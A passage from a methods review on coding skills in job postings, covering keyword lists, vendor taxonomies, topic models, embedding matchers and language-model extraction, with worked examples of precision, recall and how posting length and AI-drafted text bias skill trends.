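| A paragraph on benefits that triggers no codes | 460 | 10 | 21.7 |
| Two skills that the job newly requires | 460 | 12 | 26.1 |

If a posting grows 15 percent longer and the added text is as likely as the old text to trigger a skill code, the number of codes rises by 15 percent even though the job is the same. Counting codes per 1,000 words removes this false increase, but it creates a false 13 percent decrease when the added text describes benefits and triggers no codes. If the job now requires 12 skills instead of 10, a 20 percent increase, and the employer makes the posting 15 percent longer to describe the two new ones, the count per 1,000 words rises by only 4 percent.

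Atalay and colleagues could use counts per 1,000 words more safely because the length of their newspaper advertisements showed no trend. For postings since 2021, reporting both the raw count and the count per 1,000 words would be safer. If both move in the same direction, length alone is unlikely to be the reason. Controlling for length in a regression has the same weakness as the count per 1,000 words, since some postings are longer because the job is more demanding.

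Many studies avoid counts and measure the share of postings that mention a skill at least once. This measure also depends on length. If each word has a probability *p* of triggering a false label, the chance that a posting of *n* words gets at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that any one word triggers a false match, is 1 in 10,000, the false-positive rate is 3.9 percent for a 400-word posting and 4.5 percent for a 460-word posting. Suppose 1 percent of postings really ask for the skill and the program finds all of them. When postings lengthen from 400 to 460 words, the measured share rises from 4.9 to 5.5 percent, so demand appears to grow by more than a tenth.

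Job titles have also grown longer. BambooHR reports that the average title went from 2.4 words in 2013 to 4 in 2025, while the median stayed at 3, so a minority of very long titles account for the growth. BambooHR takes this as a sign that jobs are becoming more specialised, but employers also use titles to mention things like remote work. The share of titles that did so peaked at 4.2 percent in 2022 and had fallen to about 1.6 percent by 2025. These extra words make it harder for a program to assign the right occupation from the title.

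### Postings drafted with language models

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers have been able to produce a long posting from a single sentence. To estimate how many do so, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 304 million job postings from LinkedIn. Their method does not try to decide whether any one posting is the work of a machine. It treats a large body of text as a mixture,

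observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

and estimates α, the share of sentences that a language model wrote or substantially changed, from how often particular words appear.

In October 2023, the last month of Liang and colleagues' postings data, the estimate for all postings was 3 to 4 percent. It was roughly 5 to 10 percent for firms that advertised two or fewer jobs a year, and reached 14.1 percent among those founded after 2015. Liang and colleagues suggest that large firms have the resources to customise their postings, or reuse old ones that need little rewriting.

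Liang and colleagues tested the method on postings from before ChatGPT, to which they added known amounts of AI text. For administrative jobs, it estimated an AI share of 1.2 percent when the true share was zero and 11.6 percent when it was 10. An error of that size matters little for the young-firm estimates, but it could account for a good part of the 3 to 4 percent estimated overall. But the method also misses AI text that people have heavily edited, so they suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound.

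The share is probably much higher now, although there is no definitive figure. In a survey by Resume Genius (2026), a company that sells CV-writing tools, 51 percent of millennial hiring managers used AI to write job descriptions, the highest share of any generation. This is a share of managers, some of whom may use AI only occasionally.

Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, studied how AI drafting affects job postings through an experiment on an online marketplace for remote work. In June and July 2023, the marketplace randomly offered some new employers an AI-written first draft. The sample contained 181,962 employers, who published 50,125 postings. Employers who accepted the offer described the job in a sentence or two, and the model returned a description and a list of skills, which they could edit. About 75 percent accepted, and most edited the draft only slightly. The similarity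 between the drafts and the published postings averaged 0.89, where 1 means identical.

One employer asked for someone to build an Excel database of how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The employer named only Excel, but the AI draft of the posting asked for an expert who knew Excel well, could handle big data sets, was good at research, paid attention to detail and managed time well. The usual coding would count five skills in demand, though at least attention to detail and time management would fit almost any job.

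The offer raised the median length of a posting from 56 to 88 words. The mean barely moved, from about 98 to 100, because very long postings became shorter. The average number of skills in the marketplace's separate skills field did not change either, but this concealed differences between types of work:

| Type of work | Skills per posting, no AI offer | Difference with AI offer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.79 | +0.03 (not statistically significant) |
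| Software | 4.47 | +0.30 |
| Design | 4.81 | +0.26 |
| Writing | 4.87 | −0.22 |
| Administration | 4.84 | −0.44 |

A researcher who saw only the postings might conclude that software work had become more demanding and administrative work less demanding. New technology could plausibly have both effects, but here the two groups of employers differed only in whether they were offered a draft.

The offer also changed who advertised, so the differences are not purely a matter of wording. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, the later version of the study, Wiles and Horton (2025) report that employers with the offer were 19 percent more likely to publish a posting, and that the additional postings came from employers with less intention to hire. Hires did not increase, so using postings to track labour demand on this marketplace would have shown growth where there was none.

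The AI drafts were also vaguer. According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, an employer might have asked for a programmer with at least four years' experience who knows Python and Julia, while the AI would ask for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering. This could produce a misleading trend in skill data. Suppose 40 percent of human-written postings for programmers name Python, but only 20 percent of AI-drafted ones do. If AI drafts a tenth of the postings, the share naming Python falls to 38 percent, and if it drafts half, the share falls to 30 percent. The fall would begin soon after ChatGPT's release, when researchers would be looking for signs that AI had reduced demand for programming skills.

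The size of this effect in ordinary job postings is unknown. The marketplace covers remote work, much of it short projects, and the experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Newer models may write more specific or longer drafts. But the aggregates that Meisenbacher and colleagues built from NLx postings run from 2015 to 2025, so anyone who uses them to chart skills over time is comparing text from before and after ChatGPT. Comparing firms within a single year has the same problem. In late 2023, AI text made up 14.1 percent of postings from small firms founded after 2015 and 4.0 percent from small firms founded before 1980, so some of the difference in the skills they asked for may come from how they wrote the postings.

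## Coding skills with keyword lists and taxonomies

The simplest way to code skills is to list keywords for each skill and check whether any of them appear in a posting. *Skill Requirements across Firms and Labor Markets* (Deming and Kahn, 2018) used a version of this method that later studies have copied. The paper examined how the skills employers ask for vary between firms and cities, and whether that variation is correlated with pay.

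### From 10,000 phrases to ten skills

Deming and Kahn used nearly 45 million US postings from 2010 to 2015 for professionals, including managers, engineers, lawyers and nurses. Instead of the postings' text, they worked from skill phrases that Burning Glass had already extracted. Burning Glass had searched each posting for skills on its own list, allowing for variants, so that "ability to work as a team" counted as teamwork. It found at least one phrase in 93 percent of postings, and those postings had an average of nine. The dataset contained more than 10,000 different phrases.

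Deming and Kahn sorted some of these phrases into ten broad categories. They chose the words for cognitive skills to match the nonroutine analytical tasks of Autor, Levy and Murnane, and took the words for social skills from Deming's earlier work. Most of the other categories cover skills that employers often ask for in many kinds of job. Each phrase belongs to at most one category. Many belong to none, such as "plumbing", which is useful mainly in one trade, and "quick learner", which is hard to classify.

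A posting counts as asking for a skill if it contains at least one phrase from that category, and further mentions make no difference. Deming and Kahn then calculated the share of postings that asked for each skill, either for each firm or for each occupation in each metropolitan area. For example, 35 percent of postings for computer programmers in Washington, DC, asked for social skills, compared with 21 percent in Manchester-Nashua, New Hampshire.

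Each occupation-area combination had nearly 800 postings on average, so random errors in individual postings should largely cancel out, but errors that all go in the same direction do not.

Deming and Kahn checked their keywords by testing whether each cognitive or social keyword was more common in occupations that score higher for those skills in O\*NET. This guards against badly misplaced words, but it cannot show how often individual postings are labeled correctly, because a word can be most common in the right occupations and still mean something else in many advertisements.

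### One posting coded by hand

Here is the invented bookkeeper posting again, with one sentence added:

> Bookkeeper wanted, Dayton and Springfield. Family plumbing supplier seeks organised person to process invoices, reconcile bank statements and run payroll. QuickBooks essential, degree preferred. No management experience needed. We excel at customer service!

The table applies the ten categories to it, assuming that a program searches the text directly, ignores capitalisation, accepts British spelling and recognises QuickBooks as specialised software. The third column gives the share of professional postings that asked for each skill in Deming and Kahn's data.

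| Category | Sample keywords | Share of US professional postings | Match in the bookkeeper posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | problem solving, research, analytical | 37% | none |
| Social | communication, teamwork, negotiation | 36% | none |
| Character | organized, detail oriented, time management | 30% | "organised" |
| Writing | writing | 20% | none |
| Customer service | customer, sales, client, patient | 20% | "customer" |
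| Project management | project management | 12% | none |
| People management | supervisory, leadership, management, staff | 15% | "management" |
| Financial | budgeting, accounting, finance, cost | 16% | none |
| Computer (general) | computer, spreadsheets, Microsoft Excel | 29% | "excel" |
| Software (specific) | Java, SQL, Python | 32% | "QuickBooks" |

The program finds five skills in the posting, while a person reading it would probably find three: character, financial and specific software. Two of the program's five labels are right, a precision of 40 percent, and it finds two of the three real skills, a recall of 67 percent. It misses the financial skill, even though the advertisement is for a bookkeeper, because the owner wrote about invoices, bank statements and payroll and used none of the four financial keywords. Burning Glass's software might have avoided some of these mistakes,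 since it looks for variants of each phrase before the sorting begins.

### Ambiguous words, synonyms and negation

Some words cannot be assigned to a skill without their context. Daly, Groes and Jensen (2025), in *Skill demand versus skill use*, applied a similar method to Danish postings and to workers' own descriptions of their main tasks. Many workers answered "kasse", which means both cash register and box. Adding the word to the customer service list would count warehouse workers who pack boxes as serving customers. Daly and colleagues left it out, so many cashiers' main task went uncoded.

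Daly and colleagues sorted about 2,000 of the most frequent terms by hand and the rest with synonyms and machine learning. Their published list of common keywords still has some odd entries. "Natur" (nature), which appears about 129,000 times, is classified as a character skill. "Balance" is classified as a financial skill, although it could easily come from "work-life balance". "Padding", which appears about 27,000 times, is classified as a specialised computer skill, but it probably comes from web-page code, where it sets the blank space around text.

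Keywords can also be ambiguous in English. "Patient" is one of Deming and Kahn's customer service keywords, which probably explains why 38 percent of postings for registered nurses were coded as requiring customer service and only 19 percent as requiring cognitive skills. For nurses, the customer service label may show little more than that the posting mentions patients. A raw text search for the word would also give the label to a nursery's posting for "a patient and cheerful assistant."

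Adding synonyms to a list raises recall but often lowers precision. The synonym lists in *Skill requirements in job advertisements* include "coffee" for Java, the programming language, and "stand out" for Excel. With "coffee" on the list, a café's advertisement could count as one that requires Java programming. A person can remove such entries by reading the list, but this is slow when the list has thousands of terms, and a word that looks harmless on the list may still produce false matches in the postings.

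Keyword lists also don't account for the words around a match. "No management experience needed" contains the same keyword as "management experience essential". A program can look for "no" or "not" just before the keyword, but employers have many other ways to say they don't require a skill, such as "we will teach you Excel". The method also gives "Python essential" and "Python a plus" the same label, so it can't separate requirements from preferences even when the posting distinguishes them.

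### Long lists and saturated categories

The chance of a false label rises with the number of keywords in a category, just as it does with the number of words in a posting. Suppose each keyword appears in 5 percent of postings, independently of the other keywords and of what the job requires. A category with six keywords would then label 26 percent of postings, and one with 28 keywords would label 76 percent. The second skill would seem about three times as common as the first, although neither label contains any information about the job.

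In Daly and colleagues' lists, the 28 most common keywords make up half of all matches for character skills, compared with only six for social skills and four for writing and language. The researchers point out that ranking skills by how often their keywords appeared would have made character the most important skill across occupations, simply because the category has more words. Comparing categories in the American data is just as risky. Character skills appear in 30 percent of professional postings and writing in 20 percent, but the writing category consists of a single keyword. Comparing the same category between occupations or firms is safer, because the keyword list is the same for each.

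A skill category that applies to nearly every posting is saturated and does little to distinguish one job from another. Daly and colleagues linked postings to Danish workers who had recently started a job. Of the linked workers, 97 percent were in jobs whose postings asked for character skills, 90 percent for social skills and 88 percent for customer service. Even if demand for character skills doubled, the measured share could rise by at most three percentage points.

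Part of this saturation comes from how the researchers linked the data. They could not see which posting a worker had answered, so they combined all the postings for the same occupation at the same firm from the month the job started and the four months before. They counted a skill if any of these postings mentioned it. In the sample for their main estimates, nearly half of the workers matched three or more postings. Averaging by firm, as Deming and Kahn did, avoids this, because a firm that asks for teamwork in three of its ten postings gets a score of 30 percent.

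One remedy is to record more than whether a posting mentions a skill category. When a Danish worker's postings matched a category, they typically contained five of its keywords, a count that yes-or-no labels discard. Daly and colleagues used wage regressions for 2,750 workers to compare these labels with each category's share of the posting's keywords. The labels explained 22 percent of the variation in wages and the shares explained 29 percent, both adjusted for the number of variables.

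However, a share also depends on the other keywords in the posting. If 4 of 20 keywords are social, the social share is 20 percent. If the employer then adds five software keywords, the share falls to 16 percent, although the employer still asks for the same social skills. A researcher could mistake a rise in demand for software for a fall in demand for teamwork. Raw counts avoid that problem but grow with the length of the posting.

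### Differences in skills and differences in writing

Broad categories are more reliable for some skills than for others. In Deming and Kahn's data, 84 percent of postings for accountants and auditors listed financial skills, compared with 16 percent of all professional postings. For computer programmers, 82 percent of postings listed specific software, compared with 32 percent overall. One would expect these differences if the labels were mostly right.

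The general categories are harder to believe. Employers asked for writing in 30 percent of postings for loan officers and 25 percent of postings for lawyers, probably because law firms take the skill for granted. Of the twelve occupations that Deming and Kahn list, financial analysts and management analysts had the highest cognitive scores, at 88 and 83 percent, while lawyers had 31 percent. One reason may be that "analytical" is a cognitive keyword and a natural word for describing an analyst's job.

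Deming and Kahn also measured how much of the variation in each skill label was associated with occupation and how much with the firm. Occupation accounted for only 2 to 8 percent for most skills, but nearly 20 percent for finance and software. The firm accounted for nearly 30 percent for most skills, even after they controlled for occupation, city, education and experience. They suggest that firms recruit differently and may also use skills differently. Standard templates would produce the same pattern, so real differences in skills are hardest to separate from differences in writing style when comparing firms.

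### Vendor taxonomies and their revisions

A vendor's taxonomy contains thousands of specific skills, so a researcher can study demand for payroll software and not just "computer skills". But outsiders cannot inspect the rules that link words to labels. Lightcast's methodology page describes in some detail how the company codes occupations. Its software applies staff-written rules first and uses a machine learning model only when no rule fits. For skills, the page states little more than that Lightcast classifies postings with its own taxonomy, and it gives no figures for precision or recall. A buyer who needs them has to obtain the text of a sample of postings and check the labels by hand.

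Lightcast publishes one log of changes to its taxonomies and another of changes to the number of postings. It also recodes old postings, so adding a new label, such as "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, causes no artificial jump that month, provided that the researcher takes the whole series from a single download.

Researchers often add new years to data they already have, which can create a false break in the series. Suppose that in a 2020 download, 10 percent of 2019 postings have the label "data analysis". The vendor then adds phrases to that skill's keyword list, and in a 2023 download, 13 percent of postings have the label in every year from 2019 on. A researcher who keeps the old figure for 2019 and takes later years from the new download will see demand appear to jump by almost a third in 2020. Comparing the two downloads for a year they both cover would reveal the mistake.

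Recoding old postings with the current taxonomy does not remove every problem, because the words for a skill also change. Suppose 5 percent of programming jobs involve automated testing in both 2012 and 2022. If the taxonomy recognises the wording in 60 percent of the postings for these jobs in 2012 and 90 percent in 2022, the measured share rises from 3 to 4.5 percent. Nothing in the data would look wrong, because the same software coded every posting. The only way to detect this is to measure recall separately for old and new postings.

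Revisions also affect the number of skills per posting. If a vendor replaces one label for Microsoft Office with separate labels for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, a posting that lists all three programs will go from one skill to three. Under Deming and Kahn's method, the three programs would still count once, as general computer skills. This suggests using broad categories for long-run trends even where detailed labels are available.

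### O\*NET and ESCO as open alternatives

Anyone can download O\*NET and ESCO, and both have numbered releases, so a researcher can name the release and publish the matching program, and others can repeat the coding exactly. With Lightcast's labels, this is possible only if the researcher has kept the original download and the licence allows sharing it. ESCO also gives alternative names for many skills in all its languages, so it is the more natural choice for comparing countries.

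Neither ESCO nor O\*NET was written in the language of job advertisements. ESCO contains the skill "use spreadsheets software", while an employer is more likely to write "good with Excel". A program that looks for exact phrases will miss most such cases. Matching is harder in languages where words change their endings. Polish nouns have seven grammatical cases, so a program has to reduce every word to its basic form before matching. O\*NET's task statements are long sentences about whole occupations, and hardly any employer would repeat one word for word. Newer programs compare meanings instead of exact words, though Meisenbacher and colleagues' barista example shows that they make mistakes of their own.

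O\*NET's main advantage is its ratings from workers, which let a researcher check whether the tasks employers mention most in postings are also the ones workers consider important. ESCO has no comparable ratings. Much of Lightcast's appeal is that it codes the postings for researchers, who would otherwise need a program to apply an open taxonomy.

### Which method explains wages best?

*Skill requirements in job advertisements* proposes ranking skill-coding methods by how much of the variation in wages their skills explain. The researchers used 1,158,926 advertisements from the UK job board Reed in 2018, covering 35 industries. They compared three keyword dictionaries written by experts with three kinds of topic model, which find groups of related words without any list.

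Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most successful topic model, treats each advertisement as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. It estimates the mixtures and probabilities together, looking for those that make the observed text most likely. If "ledger", "invoices" and "reconciliation" often occur in the same advertisements, they will probably have high probabilities in one topic, which a person might then name "bookkeeping". Probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA) is an older, related method. BERTopic groups texts by similarity of meaning before looking for their typical words.

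In the published version of the study, each dictionary explained about 20 percent of the variation in wages. *Skill requirements in job advertisements* reports 32.6 percent for BERTopic, 36.5 percent for PLSA and 48.3 percent for LDA. The test needs no hand-labelled postings, judges every method by the same measure and uses a large sample, so chance has little influence on the ranking. One would also expect skills to be related to pay, and a measure full of random errors to explain less of it.

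But anything in the text that correlates with pay will improve a method's score, whether or not it is a skill. Some of the topics the models found concern working hours, benefits or the standard wording of recruitment agencies, and part-time hours and company cars predict pay well. A topic can also identify the occupation. For example, a topic full of dentistry words will explain wages well because dentists earn a lot, even if it reveals nothing about which skills a particular practice wants. The LDA result shows that advertisements contain a lot of information about wages that the dictionaries miss, but not that LDA measures skills better. The researchers say its topics are hard to interpret as skills.

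An invented example shows how a worse coder can win. Suppose jobs that require Excel pay the same on average as jobs that don't. A program that identifies them perfectly will explain none of the variation in wages. A second program also labels every posting that wants people who "excel", a phrase that happens to be common in advertisements for well-paid sales jobs. Its label covers 20 percent of postings, which pay £5,000 more on average than the rest, and the standard deviation of pay is £10,000. For a yes-or-no label that covers a share *p* of postings, with a pay difference *d* and a standard deviation σ, the share of variation explained is

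*p*(1 − *p*)*d*² / σ² = 0.2 × 0.8 × 5,000² / 10,000² = 4 percent

The wage test would prefer the second program, which is wrong about many of the postings it labels.

Comparing jobs within the same occupation and place makes the test more informative. Only 13 percent of the postings in Deming and Kahn's data gave a wage, so they used average pay for each occupation in each metropolitan area from a government survey. Controlling only for the other skills, education and experience, they found that a ten percentage point higher share of postings listing social skills was associated with about 4 percent higher pay. When they also controlled for detailed occupation, area and industry, the difference fell to about 0.5 percent but remained statistically significant. The smaller figure is better evidence for the measure, because most of the larger one reflected the kinds of jobs and places where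 postings list social skills. Deming and Kahn acknowledge that unmeasured differences between employers could explain the rest.

Even this stricter test favours skills that employers pay for. Ziegler, an economist at the University of Vienna, compared Austrian postings within the same firm and occupation and found large pay differences for managerial and analytical skills, but small ones for most soft skills. A program that coded soft skills perfectly would therefore do badly on the test. Deming and Kahn also suggest that asking for character skills may be a sign of lower-paid jobs where employers want obedience, so it is uncertain whether these skills go with higher or lower pay. Ziegler also found that employers took longer to fill vacancies with many skill requirements. This finding doesn't rely on wages and supports the view that the lists describe something real about the job, but someone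 still has to read a sample of the postings to check which skills a program has labelled correctly.

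## Coding skills with language models and testing their accuracy

A keyword program that searches for "accounting" misses the financial skills in a bookkeeper posting that says "reconcile bank statements". Language models can often connect the two phrases because their training text uses them in similar contexts. Some researchers use small models to match each sentence of a posting to a skill taxonomy, and others ask a large language model to list the skills. Neither method has a word list that a person could read to find mistakes, so the only way to find them is to check a sample of the output.

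### How the Job Ad Analysis Toolkit codes a posting

The open Job Ad Analysis Toolkit, which Meisenbacher and colleagues released in 2025, codes skills in two steps. In the first, a small language model, the classifier, labels each sentence as describing a skill or not. To train it, the researchers searched 100,000 postings for the sentences most and least similar to skill descriptions in ESCO and other taxonomies. This gave them about 250,000 examples of skill sentences and as many of other sentences.

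A larger model, the matcher, then turns each skill sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors for ESCO's skills. The measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The matcher picks the most similar ESCO skill and drops the match if the similarity is below 0.87, a cut-off the researchers chose by checking small samples by hand. A similarity of 0.87 does not mean the match has an 87 percent chance of being right.

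Besides the tasks described earlier, the toolkit found many skills in the barista advertisement. The table pairs six of them with the text that probably triggered each one.

| ESCO label | Probable source in the advertisement | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| preparing food and drinks | "Serve quality beverages in a timely and engaging manner" | Yes |
| moving and lifting | "Able to lift 40 lbs or more" | Yes |
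| show sensitivity towards different worldviews | Respecting people whose values differ | Yes, though most employers would want this |
| decide on products to be stocked | "Organize products on our shelves and restock as necessary" | Doubtful, since the barista fills the shelves but doesn't choose the products |
| leading others | "Find opportunities to lead with kindness" | Doubtful, since this is a company value and not a duty |
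| using hand tools | "Frequently required to use hands" | No |

The toolkit also tagged the café as a government contractor, perhaps because the equal-opportunity paragraph at the end mentions veterans.

Some mistakes of this kind could produce a false trend. One of the barista's doubtful tasks, assigning duties to project personnel, rose from 0.6 percent of all task labels in 2015 to 6.0 percent in 2025. Meisenbacher and colleagues present this as a gradual rise of project-based work, and they may be right. But if the program gives this label to a barista, it may also give it to a phrase that has become more fashionable. Reading a few hundred sentences with this label from each end of the period would show which explanation is better. "Interview and hire applicants" is among the 15 most common tasks in firefighter postings because, as the researchers note, the program often mistakes a description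 of the hiring process for part of the job.

### Two tests of the same classifier

Researchers often summarise precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the program's labels that are correct, and recall, the share of relevant sentences it finds. The score is close to the lower of the two when they differ a lot, so a program cannot score well by labelling everything or almost nothing. The classifier's F1 was 0.98 on the researchers' validation set. They then ran it on 5.34 million sentences from 213,000 job postings from spring 2022, and three language models judged a fresh sample of 20,000. The F1 on that sample was between 0.69 and 0.77.

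| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The precision figures are the ones that the published table calls "TPR", and the recall figures follow from the same table.

The two tests differ mainly in the sentences they used. The validation set was a tenth of the training data, held back by the researchers, so most of its sentences were either very close to a skill description or very far from one. Real postings contain many sentences in between, such as "Takes pride in being part of our team", but the validation set had few of them. The same procedure also labeled both the training and validation data, so the model was scored as correct when it repeated the procedure's mistakes. The 98 percent result shows that the model learned to reproduce the labels, but the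 lower figures are a better guide to how it performs on real postings.

Some of the gap may be due to the judges. Two people read 170 sentences on which the classifier and the judges disagreed. In 50 of them, the classifier had found a skill and none of the three judges had. One reader sided with the judges on 44 of these and the other on 33. In the other 120, at least one judge had found a skill, while the classifier had flagged only 20. One reader found a skill in 81 of these 120 and the other in 103. The classifier probably misses many real skill sentences, but an overall rate can't be estimated from disputed cases alone.

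### Human raters and the choice of cut-off

Two raters also checked 100 of the matcher's choices with a similarity between 0.87 and 0.89, deciding whether the ESCO skill fitted the sentence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58. Kappa adjusts the observed agreement, pₒ, for the agreement one would expect by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose both raters accept 70 percent of the matches. If they decided at random, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. A kappa of 0.58 would then mean that they agreed on about 82 percent of the matches and disagreed on nearly one in five.

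For those matches there may be no correct answer. Two sensible people can differ on whether "lead with kindness" expresses leadership, and longer instructions would only settle the matter by convention. Disagreement also limits how accurate a program can appear in any test. In a later check, two raters agreed on 78 percent of matches, so a program that copied one of them perfectly would score only 78 percent when judged against the other.

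In the later check, the three language models judged 16,597 matches, and the raters read a few hundred without seeing the scores. The table gives the percentage of matches each judge accepted.

| Similarity | Gemini | Llama | GPT-4o mini | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 79 | 65 | 26 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.87 | 93 | 82 | 44 | 87 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 97 | 91 | 73 | 85 | 85 |

Precision at the cut-off itself could be from 44 to 93 percent, depending on the judge. The raters read only 39 matches there, so their figures are rough too.

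Meisenbacher and colleagues estimate a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70 for the two steps combined, averaged across the three language models. That is about five or six correct skills and nearly one wrong one per posting. A high cut-off raises precision but lowers recall, and the missed skills are unlikely to be random. Employers who describe skills in unusual words will seem to ask for fewer skills.

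A cut-off is easier to defend if researchers choose it on one set of labelled postings and report accuracy on another. *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (2026) did this with 500 Chinese job postings, which annotators coded independently before resolving their disagreements.

Cut-offs also change between versions of the same tool. The 2025 study kept task matches above 0.90 because a hand check had found 7 errors in 165 matches above that level and 65 in 90 below it. The program's download page on PyPI, *Job Ad Analysis Toolkit (JAAT)*, lists a second version of the task matcher with a default of 0.87. A researcher who coded 2024 postings with one version and 2026 postings with the other could find a change in tasks that came from the software.

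### Occupation codes from job titles

Anyone who studies how skills change within an occupation must also code the occupation correctly. The toolkit gives each job title the code of the most similar title in O\*NET's list. The researchers tested this method on titles whose codes they had not assigned themselves, taken from filings to the US Labor Department in which employers who hire foreign workers report a job title and an occupation code.

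Workshift reports two tests. The later, broader one used 65,645 pairs of job titles and codes from 2008 to 2024. The toolkit and three other public tools, SOCcer, NIOCCS and SOCkit, matched the employer's six-digit code for 30 to 49 percent of the pairs. In the earlier test, which used 77,562 pairs, the toolkit matched 32 percent of six-digit codes but 62 percent of two-digit codes, which represent broad groups such as office and administrative support.

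Job titles alone often can't identify a detailed occupation. O\*NET lists "data analyst" under nine occupations, from statisticians to survey researchers, but the toolkit codes every data analyst as a financial quantitative analyst. If firms of all kinds began hiring data analysts, the coded data would wrongly show a boom in finance. Workshift puts the accuracy ceiling for coding by title at roughly 70 percent and suggests that better tools will also have to read the tasks in the posting. The employers' codes are not fully reliable either, because the minimum wage for a foreign worker depends on the occupation, which gives employers a reason to choose a code with a lower minimum.

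*Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that looks up the official definitions of occupations before choosing one. It matched the expert's detailed code for 42.6 percent of 36,062 job descriptions from a health study. People find the task hard too, and expert coders agreed with one another 51 to 56 percent of the time. Older tools had scored 46 to 79 percent on data like those they were trained on, but 17 to 26 percent on other data. Many of the descriptions in such studies are only a few words long, so a full posting should be easier to code.

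Wrong codes matter less when researchers use them only to attach scores to jobs than when they count postings in a detailed occupation, because neighbouring occupations tend to have similar scores. Langezaal and colleagues used their codes to look up workers' exposure to hazards and were right in 90 to 99 percent of cases. *Efficiency of autocoding programs for converting job descriptors into standard occupational classification* (2019) found only modest agreement between automatic and manual codes at six digits, but strong agreement between the O\*NET scores linked to those codes.

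Some coding methods hide doubtful cases by always assigning a code. The toolkit returns its nearest title even when the match is poor. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) coded job titles from online CVs with a prompt that included the instruction "a best or random guess is fine" for cases where no suitable code existed. The finished data don't distinguish random guesses from confident codes. It would be better to let the model answer "unclear" and to report how often it does.

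### Asking a large language model for the skills

Researchers can describe what they want to a large language model in a prompt instead of collecting training examples. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, used a single prompt on advertisements from ten countries to extract technical skills, soft skills, an occupation code and whether any of the skills related to AI or data. Hiltz, Victor and Perron (2026), in *From Job Postings to Curriculum Decisions*, had a model label each skill as required or preferred, a distinction that keyword lists miss. They collected 41,584 US postings with search terms from social work and kept those relevant to social work graduates.

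Hiltz and colleagues checked the extracted skills by reading a sample and having a second model compare them with the original text. Extraction worked best for named therapies and software, and less well for soft skills that employers described in sentences. They judged the results accurate enough for planning a degree programme but not for matching people to jobs. *Chinese-SkillSpan* (2026), which gave several language models the same prompt and compared their answers with human labels, also found that general skills such as teamwork were harder to extract than language or practical skills. Claims about rising demand for soft skills therefore need more checking than claims about demand for Python.

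Language models can also infer skills that a posting does not name. For example, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, note that a posting that asks for the ability to publish in international journals implies English and academic writing. They argue that counting only named skills makes postings hard to compare, because an employer who asks for "Python and R" seems to want more skills than one who asks for "relevant software". To capture implied skills, they had a language model write job-advertisement sentences for ESCO skills and trained their matcher on those sentences.

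This gain carries a risk for anyone studying change. Asked about the invented bookkeeper posting, a model might add Excel because bookkeepers generally use it. The addition would probably be correct, but it would come from the model's general knowledge, not from the employer. If a model fills in the usual skills for each job title, postings for the same occupation will look alike, and changes in the work will appear only once the model's training text reflects them. Fixed occupational scores have the same weakness, which is why researchers turned to postings. One safeguard is to require the model to quote the words that support each skill and have an ordinary program check that the quotation is in the posting.

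Models also return skills with no basis in the text, or mark the wrong words. *Job Skill Extraction via LLM-Centric Multi-Module Framework* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scored several systems on six sets of job-advertisement sentences in which people had marked the skills. GPT-3.5 had an average F1 of 6 percent without examples and about 32 percent with well-chosen ones. The team's own system, a small open model trained for the task and given similar labelled sentences and ESCO definitions with each query, reached 42 percent. These scores count a skill as found only if the model marks exactly the same words as the annotator. Under looser matching, the team's system scored 65 percent. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models would surely do better, but strict scoring would still penalise a model that marked "advanced Excel" where the annotator had marked "Excel".

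### Changing the prompt or the model

Changing the prompt may change the results. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) tested four versions of a question about how much AI helps with a task, using one model and 329 work tasks. Among the three versions that asked about benefits, rank correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.77. Switching models mattered at least as much. Scores from Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, both from the same company, had a correlation of 0.77, but the correlation between Sonnet and GPT-4o mini was only 0.31. Skill extraction should be more stable, because noticing that a posting mentions Excel takes far less judgement than rating the usefulness of AI. Coding vague skills probably falls somewhere between those two tasks.

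A provider may also replace its model during a project, so using one fixed model for all years is safer. Researchers can download an open model and keep it, as Hiltz and colleagues did when they ran theirs on their own computers. But running a large model on hundreds of millions of postings is expensive, and switching to a new model would mean coding them all again.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, used a cheaper method to code 752.6 million Chinese job advertisements. They used a language model to extract phrases from a sample of 2.31 million descriptions and to help decide which phrases meant the same thing. For example, "Maintain client relationships" covers 797 different wordings. They then wrote search patterns for each of 20,721 requirements and 44,479 tasks, kept the patterns that worked best on the sample, and fixed the list. An ordinary program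 can search all five years of advertisements with the same rules in a few hours.

Searching with patterns chosen to reproduce a language model's extractions combines the model's ability to recognise synonyms with the stability of a keyword list, and a person can inspect the patterns. However, a fixed list cannot recognise phrases that employers invent later. Testing the patterns against the model's extractions shows that the search is faithful to the model, but if the model misread a kind of phrase, the patterns will repeat its mistake across hundreds of millions of advertisements.

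### Human labels and language models as judges

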